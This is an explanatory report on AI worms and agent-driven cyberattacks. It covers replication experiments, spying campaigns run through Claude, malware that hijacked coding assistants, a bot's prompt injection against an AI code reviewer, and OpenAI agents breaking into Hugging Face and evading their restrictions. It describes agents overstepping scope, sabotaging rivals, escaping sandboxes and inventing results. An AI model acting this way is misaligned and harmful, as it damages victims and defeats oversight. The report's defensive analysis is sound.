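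Where the model runs matters more to defenders than which term is used. If a botnet's devices all take orders from one model on one server, investigators can look for that server, but there is no central server to find if the captured devices can run the model themselves.

Others objected to Anthropic's tone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026) that the study was an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration." Anthropic has commercial reasons to stress the dangers of open-weight models, which compete with its own, and Engadget notes that it filed to go public soon after the study. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to study after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it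 as a prediction. Her caution seems right for the botnet that Amodei described, because the experiments never broke into a protected device or a commercial data centre.

### How far each experiment got

The two studies tested different parts of the problem. Guan and colleagues made the break-ins hard but gave their worm access to good processors. Anthropic studied poor processors, with break-ins that were easy.

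| | Toronto worm | Anthropic's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model directing the attack | Unnamed model that fits on one GPU | GLM-5.2 on a separate server |
| How it got in | Many kinds of flaw and mistake | Open port with no password |
| What it installed | Its own program, plus the same model in the GPU test | A small Llama model |
| Extent of spread | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |
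| Test of running a model on the target's hardware | Worked in 69% of 32 attempts | Qwen3.5-9B managed it on 8 of 9 hardware types |

The Toronto worm is a more convincing example of a worm than Anthropic's, because it had to deal with unfamiliar networks and varied flaws and because it attacked with the same model that it installed on GPU machines. The Toronto worm also needs much less progress to become dangerous. A better model of the same size would write fewer faulty attacks, and somebody could substitute one without redesigning the rest. Anthropic's version would need a model that fits on household devices, completes the whole cycle and breaks into targets with at least basic security. The study did not demonstrate a model that could do all of this.

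But Anthropic's study makes it harder to assume that a shortage of GPUs will contain AI worms. A worm that can use a group of cheap devices has far more potential hosts, even if each group is slow.

### Why account bans do not work and ordinary defences do

The provider of a closed model such as Claude can stop an agent by refusing its requests, limiting their number or closing the account, even if the agent's software is still running on a stolen machine. A worm with its own copy of an open-weight model sends no requests to a provider. Guan and colleagues call refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm.

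An open-weight model may refuse to help with an attack because its developer trained it to. But anyone who has the weights can alter them, and the developer cannot take them back. Canal says there is "nothing robust so far" that would stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. In work with the safety organisation FAR.AI, his company found that almost any method a person could find online for removing safeguards was effective.

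Defending the machines themselves works better, because a worm still has to get in, move around and send data. The Toronto researchers recommend repairing known flaws quickly, using AI tools to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and *segmentation*, which means dividing a network so that a captured machine can reach only a few others. FakeCorp had no segmentation, and the researchers say even a basic form would have limited the worm considerably. Requiring a fresh identity check for each connection would make shared passwords less useful to the worm.

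Companies could also pay special attention to their GPUs. If a company found all the captured GPUs and blocked connections to outside ones, the other copies of the worm would have no model to direct them. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, because the remaining copies would redirect their questions, but this can't be true if the subset contains every machine that runs the model. The company would still have to repair the flaws, since the worm can return to a cleaned machine.

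The Toronto worm also left recognisable traces. It made regular connections over unusual network ports, added its own login keys to machines and used the same credentials on one machine after another. Existing security software can look for all of these, although a worm built to hide might avoid leaving some of them.

Household devices are harder to protect because their owners rarely watch network traffic or install updates. Anthropic suggests that internet providers look for large transfers of model files and restrict infected customers' connections. Television boxes already download gigabytes of video, so a large upload would probably be a better warning sign than a large download. Splitting a model across 15 boxes also makes each file smaller and therefore harder to spot.

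Evidence from Mirai suggests that restricting connections helps. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. The recovery rate was already fairly high without quarantine, but the extra 18 percentage points could matter a great deal against a worm that takes a day or two to infect each new device.

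Manufacturers could prevent many of the infections. The UK already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, a rule that Anthropic cites as a model. Owners can change passwords, turn off the developers' port and replace boxes that no longer get security updates. Bailey told Engadget that the right response to AI worms looks much like what security specialists have recommended for years, and that rogue agents will also struggle against well-protected devices. Mirai exploited default passwords in 2016, but a decade later shops still sell television boxes that anyone on the same network can control.

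## Attacks by people who use AI agents or target them

Criminals and government spies have used AI agents to attack real organisations since at least 2025. In most of the published cases, people clearly started the attack and chose the victims. Some of these attacks also targeted AI systems, either to steal from them or to make them help with the attack.

### GTG-1002: a spying campaign run through Claude Code

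In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days it banned the accounts it found and notified victims.

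The operators had built a framework in which Claude split each attack into small jobs and handed them to other Claude agents. On its own, a job such as checking whether a password worked looked like routine security work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The agents mostly used standard open-source hacking tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, or taking data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. Measured by time, the human share would usually be well below 10%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort, so the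 80% to 90% is best read as a rough estimate.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

There is little public evidence. The report does not name the victims, explain why Anthropic blames the Chinese state, or list technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and it has a commercial interest in the report's advice that defenders use more AI. But its later reports include technical traces, and Google has since described similar operations, so the general account is credible even though outsiders cannot check the percentages.

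Anthropic does not report that the group attacked any AI system, and nothing copied itself. Banning the accounts cut the attackers off from Claude.

### Agents working for other spies and criminals

Within a year, every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated was working in a similar way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases all involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos class. These are the main ones:

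| Group | Who gave the orders | Reach | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian or European | Rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them students | About 50 organisations | Looked for zero-days in security products and scouted targets |
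| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | About 200 customers of one software provider, among others | In one operation, did nearly all the work of taking login tokens for over 40 companies in 34 hours |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and media targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Scouted targets and reviewed code for flaws |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel and finance platforms | Tested targets for flaws in parallel |

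GTG-10007 ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms." A lead agent divided the work among many others, and saved notes let each session continue where the last one stopped. Unlike the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, these had a structure that their operators designed. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

In these operations, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack's autonomy is a poor guide to the harm it does. The methods were familiar, but one person could now handle more victims at once.

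By November 2026, at least one attacker had dropped the human approval that GTG-1002 required before exploiting a flaw. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google's threat analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, works out what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

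Google claimed that attackers had, for the first time, automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, overstates this. A person still built exploit_agent and connected it to its language models, and one comment described it as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't show which break-ins, if any, ran unsupervised from start to finish.

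Attackers no longer need to build such systems themselves. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals and others had been using ARTEX, a free AI tool meant for authorised security testing, against banks, hospitals, governments and other organisations since at least August. Google says such tools are fast but leave traces that make them easier to detect.

### Malware that asked the victim's coding assistant for help

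In August 2025 attackers used other people's AI assistants in a theft. They took over accounts belonging to the makers of Nx, a tool for building software, and published malicious versions of it. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). StepSecurity reports that the malicious versions appeared on August 26 and stayed online for just over five hours.

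The malware looked for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked whether the victim had Claude Code, Google's Gemini assistant or Amazon's Q installed. If so, it started the assistant with permission checks switched off and told it to search the computer for sensitive files, as Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* explains. The malware then posted the data publicly to the victim's GitHub account. Deepwatch, a security company, says some of the data stayed public for days and included keys for OpenAI's models.

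The assistants often failed to steal data for the attackers. Deepwatch notes that the models' safety training blocked some of the requests. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a blog post, cites figures from the security company Wiz that about half the compromised computers had an AI assistant and that stealing data through it worked less than 25% of the time. If the second figure refers to the computers that had an assistant, AI helped the attackers on fewer than one in eight of the compromised computers. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the theft would have been serious even without AI.

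People directed this attack through ordinary malware, which used the assistants as unwitting tools. Each victim had downloaded the malware with Nx, and it did not spread from one computer to another.

A more recent method gives the model less opportunity to refuse. Google suspects that a North Korean group was behind attacks on cryptocurrency companies in 2026 that began with fake job recruiters. Once inside, the attackers edited Claude Code's settings files in the companies' internal code. Starting Claude Code then automatically downloaded a *backdoor*, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. The settings file, rather than the model, apparently triggered the download, so safety training would not have prevented it.

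### An AI bot that tried to trick an AI reviewer

The hackerbot-claw account, which described itself as an autonomous agent, made the clearest known attempt by a purported AI attacker to manipulate an AI system outside a test (Sharma, 2026, *hackerbot-claw*). One of its targets was a software project that used Claude Code to review changes proposed by strangers. The bot proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file for Claude with instructions to alter a page, save the alteration to the project and post a false approval. When that failed, the bot tried again with instructions disguised as the project's review policy.

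Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised both attempts, refused and warned the project not to accept the changes. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The project had also limited Claude to reading proposals and posting comments, so Claude could not have saved the alteration even if the trick had worked. The project's other settings were much looser and went against Anthropic's advice. Sharma mentions the limit on Claude but concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign.

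The bot did far more damage to ordinary software. It attacked awesome-go, a popular list of programming resources, six times in 18 hours, changing its approach each time, and the last two attempts succeeded. It also stole an access token from Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Somebody then used the token to delete years of published releases and upload a suspicious add-on for code editors. Sharma's count of projects where the bot ran its own code varies between four and six within the article.

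Nobody has established who was behind the account. Robinson (2026) calls the activity an autonomous attack campaign in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a warning issued through the Open Source Security Foundation. Upwind guesses in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* that a professional security tester was responsible. The bot left a message at Trivy that supports this, claiming it had cancelled the dangerous token for the project's safety. But a responsible tester is unlikely to have deleted the releases. Upwind also writes that the bot manipulated AI reviewers to get past security, which is wrong about the one documented case.

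The campaign moved from project to project because the bot kept scanning for new targets. The bot did not install copies of itself on the machines it reached.

### Theft from AI companies and their customers

GTG-50020 had more success against an AI system. The group placed malicious instructions in a sandbox that an AI company used for automatic evaluations, and obtained the sandbox's credentials. These included several AI providers' *API keys*, which let a program use a provider's models at the key owner's expense. The group switched to the stolen keys for its own attacks. It then repeated a method that had worked against about 30 AI companies, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

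This was a prompt injection attack by a group that used AI agents, but Anthropic does not say whether a person or an agent wrote the malicious text. People set the goal and the list of targets. All the attacks came from the group's own equipment, and no captured system attacked another.

Several other groups used prompt injection to extract keys from services built on LiteLLM, a program that connects software to different companies' models. Criminals also tampered with LiteLLM itself. The Next Web reports that the tampering could expose keys at many of the organisations that use it, and that the attackers made money from stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

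A stolen key lets attackers run their agents at someone else's expense and under that person's name. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has seen victims charged more than $100,000 in a day and as much as $1 million in total for fraudulent use. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Buyers of cheap access can also become victims. One group, GTG-50021, sold "Claude" subscriptions that secretly ran on a different model and installed a program that stole the customers' real Claude logins.

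### Personal agents and Moltbook

Personal agents such as OpenClaw are attractive targets because they hold their owners' credentials and read messages from strangers. Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw agents among the methods opportunistic criminals use, but does not describe a specific victim.

A single post on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, could reach thousands of agents. No prompt worm is known to have spread far there, but an attacker who wants credentials needs only one vulnerable agent among the thousands that read a post.

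### No self-replicating agent found in the wild

A limited search of news and security reports up to December 2026 found no self-replicating AI agents outside tests, only laboratory worms. In October, 24 Chasa's Bulgarian news report *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* said Anthropic had stressed that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist. In November, TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* described AI worms as experiments, not cases seen in the field.

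Such a case could still have occurred without anyone noticing it or making it public. None of the organisations that Anthropic's test agents entered by mistake had detected the intrusion, and a criminal would have more reason to hide one.

Some malware uses a language model while it runs. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses Google's Gemini, rather than a model bundled with the malware, to interpret what is on an infected device and decide what to do next.

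Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, considers people who use AI to improve their hacking a bigger current threat than AI systems going rogue, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). The cases so far support his view. They also suggest that criminals may not have bothered with self-replication partly because they can already steal access to better models than a worm could carry, or buy that access for as little as ten cents per million tokens.

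## What the cases share, and what limits spread on the open internet

In several of the main cases, agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. But in the cases below, agents put a model on a new machine only when researchers had told them to.

| Case | Who set the goal | Target and its weakness | Coordination | What copied itself | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set the exercises, agents chose the victim | A company's live systems, open through leaked credentials and unsafe handling of datasets | About 700 agents, unplanned | Nothing | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
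| Claude's hacking exercises, 2026 | Anthropic set the exercises, agents strayed onto real companies | Live sites with well-known flaws or leaked credentials | None | Nothing | The runs finished, mostly unnoticed |
| UK institute's test, July 2026 | AISI set the exercise, an agent chose to target developers | A GitHub project whose maintainer rejected the code | A few agents reused others' accounts | Nothing | AISI staff stopped the runs |
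| Three Claude agents, one backend | Anthropic gave conflicting jobs, agents chose sabotage | Each other's programs, on a machine all three could control | Rivals, though many made a truce | Some malware, by Anthropic's account | A truce, a lockout or the time limit |
| AgentWorm | Researchers | OpenClaw assistants on default settings | Agents only passed the text on | Text | A failed hop or the five-hop limit |
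| Palisade's replication test | Researchers | Websites with one planted flaw and no defences | Each replica launched the next | A model and its harness | Researchers, after three hops |
| Toronto worm | Researchers | 33 machines, all vulnerable, with no antivirus or firewall | Copies shared out targets and passwords | Its program, plus the model in a separate test | The seven-day limit |
| Anthropic's device test | Researchers | Emulated Android devices with an open control port | Not reported | A large model installed a smaller one | The end of the trial |
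| GTG-1002, 2025 | Spies whom Anthropic links to China | About 30 organisations, a handful breached | Agents in a structure people designed | Nothing | Anthropic banned the accounts |

### Leaked keys, shared services and broad permissions

Exposed credentials helped the attackers in most of the break-ins. An agent found 14 Hugging Face keys in a public dataset, a security vendor's scanner leaked its keys to Claude, and the Toronto worm tried passwords from one machine on the next. The laboratory examples are weaker evidence because the researchers planted the vulnerabilities. But the Hugging Face keys were real, and an ordinary thief could have used them just as well.

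Agents also made heavy use of services that many others could write to or download from, such as OpenAI's package store, GitHub and PyPI. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes another example that came to light in September. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. They traded answers and ways around their restrictions, although their internet access was meant to be effectively read-only. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used in this way. They also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a public store for Ruby software. Agents can thus use publicly writable sites both to exchange messages and to deliver malware.

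Broad permissions made the damage worse. A Hugging Face server that only needed to open datasets also held credentials for production systems, and any one of the three Claude agents could lock out the other two. By contrast, the Claude reviewer that hackerbot-claw tried to trick had too few permissions to do much harm.

The cases differ most in how well the victims defended themselves. Hundreds of agents got through Hugging Face's real defences but did not install a model there. The agents and worms that did install models faced machines with no defences. No published case involves agents or worms installing a model on a machine with real defences, which is the main reason to look closely at what would stop a worm on the open internet.

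### Getting from a break-in to lasting spread

A captured machine needs enough memory to run a model. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, though they expect more targets as companies install GPUs and capable models shrink. The open-weight models that spread best are still large. GLM-5.2, the only one that completed Anthropic's whole test, has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*. At the same number of bytes per parameter as Palisade's largest Qwen model, it would take up about 725 gigabytes and need at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs.

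In comments carried by Boston 25 News, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea that the smartest current models could spread this way "completely unrealistic" because they need massive data centres. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence made a similar point about Claude Mythos in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They are right about models of that size. But Thickstun also said he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence four months earlier, using models that need only one or two GPUs.

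Some agents could avoid the memory problem. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that an OpenClaw agent is defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes and can call a commercial model over the internet. Those files are about two million times smaller than Palisade's 119-gigabyte model, so the agent could move to almost any computer. However, it would depend on an account that the model's provider could close.

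How long it takes to move the weights depends on the connection. At one gigabit a second, a common speed between servers, 119 gigabytes take about 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second would need about 13 hours. Transfer timeouts were a typical cause of failure in Palisade's tests, even though both containers were on the same server. An agent can instead have the victim's machine download an open-weight model from a public site, which avoids the slow upload and looks more like normal traffic.

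Patched machines are a bigger obstacle than the experiments suggest. Clark estimates that a complete attack by the Toronto worm succeeds about 37% of the time, or roughly once in three attempts, but every machine in that network had a flaw. If only one machine in ten had a usable flaw, the worm would need about 27 attempts for each new infection. Scanning would let it skip some of the machines it couldn't infect, but each extra attempt would still use scarce processing time and give defenders another chance to notice it.

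An attacker can get around this by finding a flaw in a widely used program. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, cites a worm that researchers at the security company Calif built with the help of AI models. It could take over an account on the messaging service WeChat, read private messages and spread to the user's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. A worm that doesn't have to carry a language model can be small and fast, so AI may contribute more to mass infections by finding flaws than by being part of the malware.

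A worm that carries a model has to choose between speed and stealth. Anthropic considers this an advantage for defenders because downloads of several gigabytes and unusual traffic between machines would reveal the worm, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. However, Palisade's agents set up each replica with different folders, startup scripts and settings, so security software that looks for a fixed pattern would miss many of them. Heavy GPU use is harder to hide, but defenders have to monitor the GPU to notice it.

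If an agent rents computing power instead of capturing it, the last obstacle is paying for it. At the prices Palisade gives, one copy of its largest model would cost $120 to $192 a day, and a copy of one of the smaller models would cost $24 to $48. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, warns that an agent renting its own hardware would be beyond its developer's reach. He says the agent could pay for the service itself or run at the expense of people who don't know it is there. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has considered both possibilities, including a worm that sells its model's output through a freelancing site.

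Stealing resources looks easier for an agent than earning them. Criminals already run agents on stolen API keys, whereas Mythos 5 spent most of a long run trying to register a single account on PyPI. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, reported by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba in December 2025, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. This shows that an agent can turn computing power into money without being asked, but not that it could earn enough to keep many copies running. Copies on rented servers are also easier to remove than copies on hijacked machines, because a cloud company can close the account.

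### How fast copies could multiply

Suppose that every copy keeps running and that the number of copies doubles every *T* hours. Starting from one copy, the number after *t* hours is

*N* = 2^(*t*/*T*)

Palisade used the replication times and success rates it had measured to build a public simulator of this kind of growth. The Decoder reports that in the simulation Opus produced 13,000 replicas within 12 hours, doubling every 53 minutes on average. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because the simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in its tests.

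The published figure is probably too high even for such targets. If each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, the middle of Palisade's measured range, and succeeds 81% of the time, one copy becomes about 13,300 in 12 hours. This is so close to the published figure that the simulator seems to give every replica Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate. But in the tests Opus installed a Qwen model, which replicated in only 19% of runs. With those two success rates and the same 45-minute interval, one Opus agent and its Qwen replicas would produce about 65 copies in 12 hours.

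Worms on household devices would be far slower. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect "a doubling time of days". At one day per doubling, the fast end of that estimate, reaching 13,000 copies would take nearly 14 days. The Toronto worm spread at a similar pace on much better processors. It took about five days to infect half of its 33 machines, or a little over a day per doubling.

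The formula also has to allow for defenders, who remove some copies while the worm makes others. If they do so at a steady rate and a copy lasts *L* hours on average, the number becomes

*N* = 2^(*t*/*T*) × e^(−*t*/*L*)

The population shrinks when *L* is less than *T* / ln 2, or about 1.44 × *T*. In other words, the worm dies out if defenders remove more than half of the copies in the time their number would otherwise take to double.

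| Doubling time without removal | Time to reach 13,000 copies | Shrinks if copies last, on average, less than |
|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | 12 hours | 76 minutes |
| 1 day | 13.7 days | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 41 days | 4.3 days |

No human team could keep up with the first of these worms. Even a worm whose copies double once a day would keep spreading despite most companies' current response. Palisade cites ten days as a typical time to detect an intruder, and removing copies at that pace would only lengthen the doubling time from 24 hours to about 28.

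When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices were infected by the Mirai botnet, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, which means they lasted about 5.5 days on average, assuming a steady rate of removal. When customers received no notice, infections lasted about ten days on average. Both removal rates are too slow to stop a worm from spreading if it doubles every three days or faster. But a quarantined device stops infecting others as soon as the provider restricts its connection, which counts as removal for this calculation. The provider's speed in detecting the infection therefore matters most, and the owner can take longer to clean the device.

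No worm can keep doubling indefinitely, because it runs out of machines to infect, which is called saturation. A common model multiplies the growth rate by (1 − *N*/*K*), where *N* is the number of infected machines and *K* is the total number that were vulnerable at the start. The growth rate has halved once half of those machines are infected, and it reaches zero when all of them are. The Toronto worm slowed in this way. At its early pace it would have infected the second half of the network in little more than a day, but in the two days it had left, it gained only about four more machines on average.

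Saturation also limits the botnet of television boxes. A network as large as Kimwolf has room for about 133,000 copies, and a worm that doubled daily would fill it in 17 days. After that, spreading faster would not help. To keep growing, the worm would need more vulnerable devices or a smaller model, and defenders can reduce the number of vulnerable devices by patching them.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

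Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) calls for AI companies to slow down. Drawing on the Hugging Face attack, he worried that a similar swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) by building a lasting botnet, and that the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His claim is about what a swarm could do, so the absence of an attack by September 2027 would not by itself refute it.

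The argument starts from the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which Amodei describes as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues supports much of this, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that many knew was out of bounds, and some gave up their own chances in order to help. But "fanatically" goes too far, because the agent that proposed these sacrifices backed out of making one. The targets also had some connection to the task, because the agents hoped to find out how OpenAI would score their exercises. Sabin objects that safety filters were missing, but this matters more for how often such a swarm might form than for what it could do once it existed.

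He also assumes that other swarms will be similarly misaligned. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him as saying that less severe incidents have happened "across the industry, including at Anthropic". The Claude exercises, the UK institute's test and the agents on the German wiki support his view. A sceptic can answer that most of the break-ins happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and that several came from one supplier's mistake. Even so, criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says that some attackers switched to such models after Claude refused to help them.

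The short timescale depends on how fast agents improve. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. On that trend, agents would handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long by the end of Amodei's period. Palisade's results rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, which shows how quickly agents can improve, but the gain came from better copying and setup on easy targets. An agent that can complete tasks eight times as long won't necessarily get through defences that stopped it before, and no published measurement links task length to the ability to get through defences.

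The weakest part of the argument is how a capable swarm would take control of the internet, and Amodei gives few details about it. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for a single takeover to be likely, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and said anybody can invent a frightening plot without showing how it would happen.

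Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made a more specific objection. He said a traditional botnet costs almost nothing to run, but an AI swarm needs a model and computing power. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computing. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." These limits are real but weaker than he suggests, because the Toronto worm was designed to run on its victims' processors and criminals use commercial models through other people's accounts. The limits would work best against a swarm that needed the most powerful models, for the reasons Thickstun gives.

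A worm that doubled every three days could in principle go from one copy to a million in two months, so speed is not the main problem with the forecast. But it would run out of vulnerable machines long before it had infected the whole internet, and defenders would respond within those two months. A botnet of a few million badly protected devices is much more plausible, because people have already built one without AI. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Kimwolf botnet briefly surpassed Google in a ranking of the most popular websites.

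Amodei's warning about damage doesn't depend on a takeover. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause billions of dollars in damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024 one security firm's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, with no attacker involved. Agents reached the clusters of Hugging Face, a company whose files many developers download. The forecast of serious damage therefore has reasonable support, but there is very little for the part about the entire internet.

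### Blaming AI for the November outages

In November 2026, separate failures hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought "SI", meaning superintelligence, could be responsible. In the same remarks, he said the failures were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not cyberattacks.

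The explanations so far are ordinary. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the FAA's trouble was linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity. Neither officials nor the companies have reported evidence of malicious AI activity.

The timing of several large failures in one month is not evidence that a swarm caused them, though it looks suspicious to people who have just read about swarms. The link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, rested on matching traces in both companies' records.

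## What AI companies, defenders and governments have done in response

Since July 2026, OpenAI has rebuilt much of the environment where it tests its models and has paused training twice. Outside researchers have started working inside OpenAI and Anthropic, though critics consider OpenAI's terms too narrow. California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why AI companies are exposed

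A new model is least restricted inside the company that made it. To test how well the model can hack, the company has to give it a computer, a target and plenty of time, and switch off the filters that would normally block the attempt. OpenAI acknowledges that its research often runs without the safeguards built into its products.

The number of agents adds to the risk. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July tests, so behavior seen in only one agent in a thousand could still have happened dozens of times. The company also says that technical faults and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Some agents will always get stuck, and in July the stuck agents were the most likely to look for a way around their limits.

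Agents share services such as the package store, so a flaw in one service can undo the separation between thousands of sandboxes. Research clusters also hold the weights of unreleased models, which a spy or rival company would want to steal. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs that they are working against their developers, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) of two dangers from the models themselves. A misaligned model might run itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with the model meant to succeed it.

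### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes serve five purposes:

- Separation: High-risk agents now have to run in isolated virtual machines with no direct route to the internet. If a task needs web pages, the agent can get them only through a controlled service. OpenAI is restricting or replacing the other services that agents share.
- Independent layers: One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and another surrounds the whole cluster. OpenAI designed them so that an agent that takes over one service cannot loosen the limits on its own connection.
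- Monitoring: Automated systems review what agents write and do in all training and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Astra models the requirement covers all other use with tools too.
- Training: OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for help or stopping. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.
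- Incident response: New rules set out which warnings staff must pass on, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models under review, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has the benefit of hindsight, because it had used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if people had responded as they did in June, when they let the test continue.

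The response to an alert may therefore matter more than the alert itself. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it. The new rule still depends on people following it during an expensive training run. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically when nobody responds.

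The changes to training address two causes of the attack: impossible exercises and goals picked up from other agents. It is harder to predict how well agents will keep to this training throughout a long task. In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 after three more steps. OpenAI says it is building training exercises in which an agent must stay within its permissions even after it finds exposed credentials or meets persuasive peer agents, but it has not yet published results showing how much these exercises help.

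### Pauses in training and testing

After the July discovery, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28.

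In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, but it again paused training of its most capable models. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

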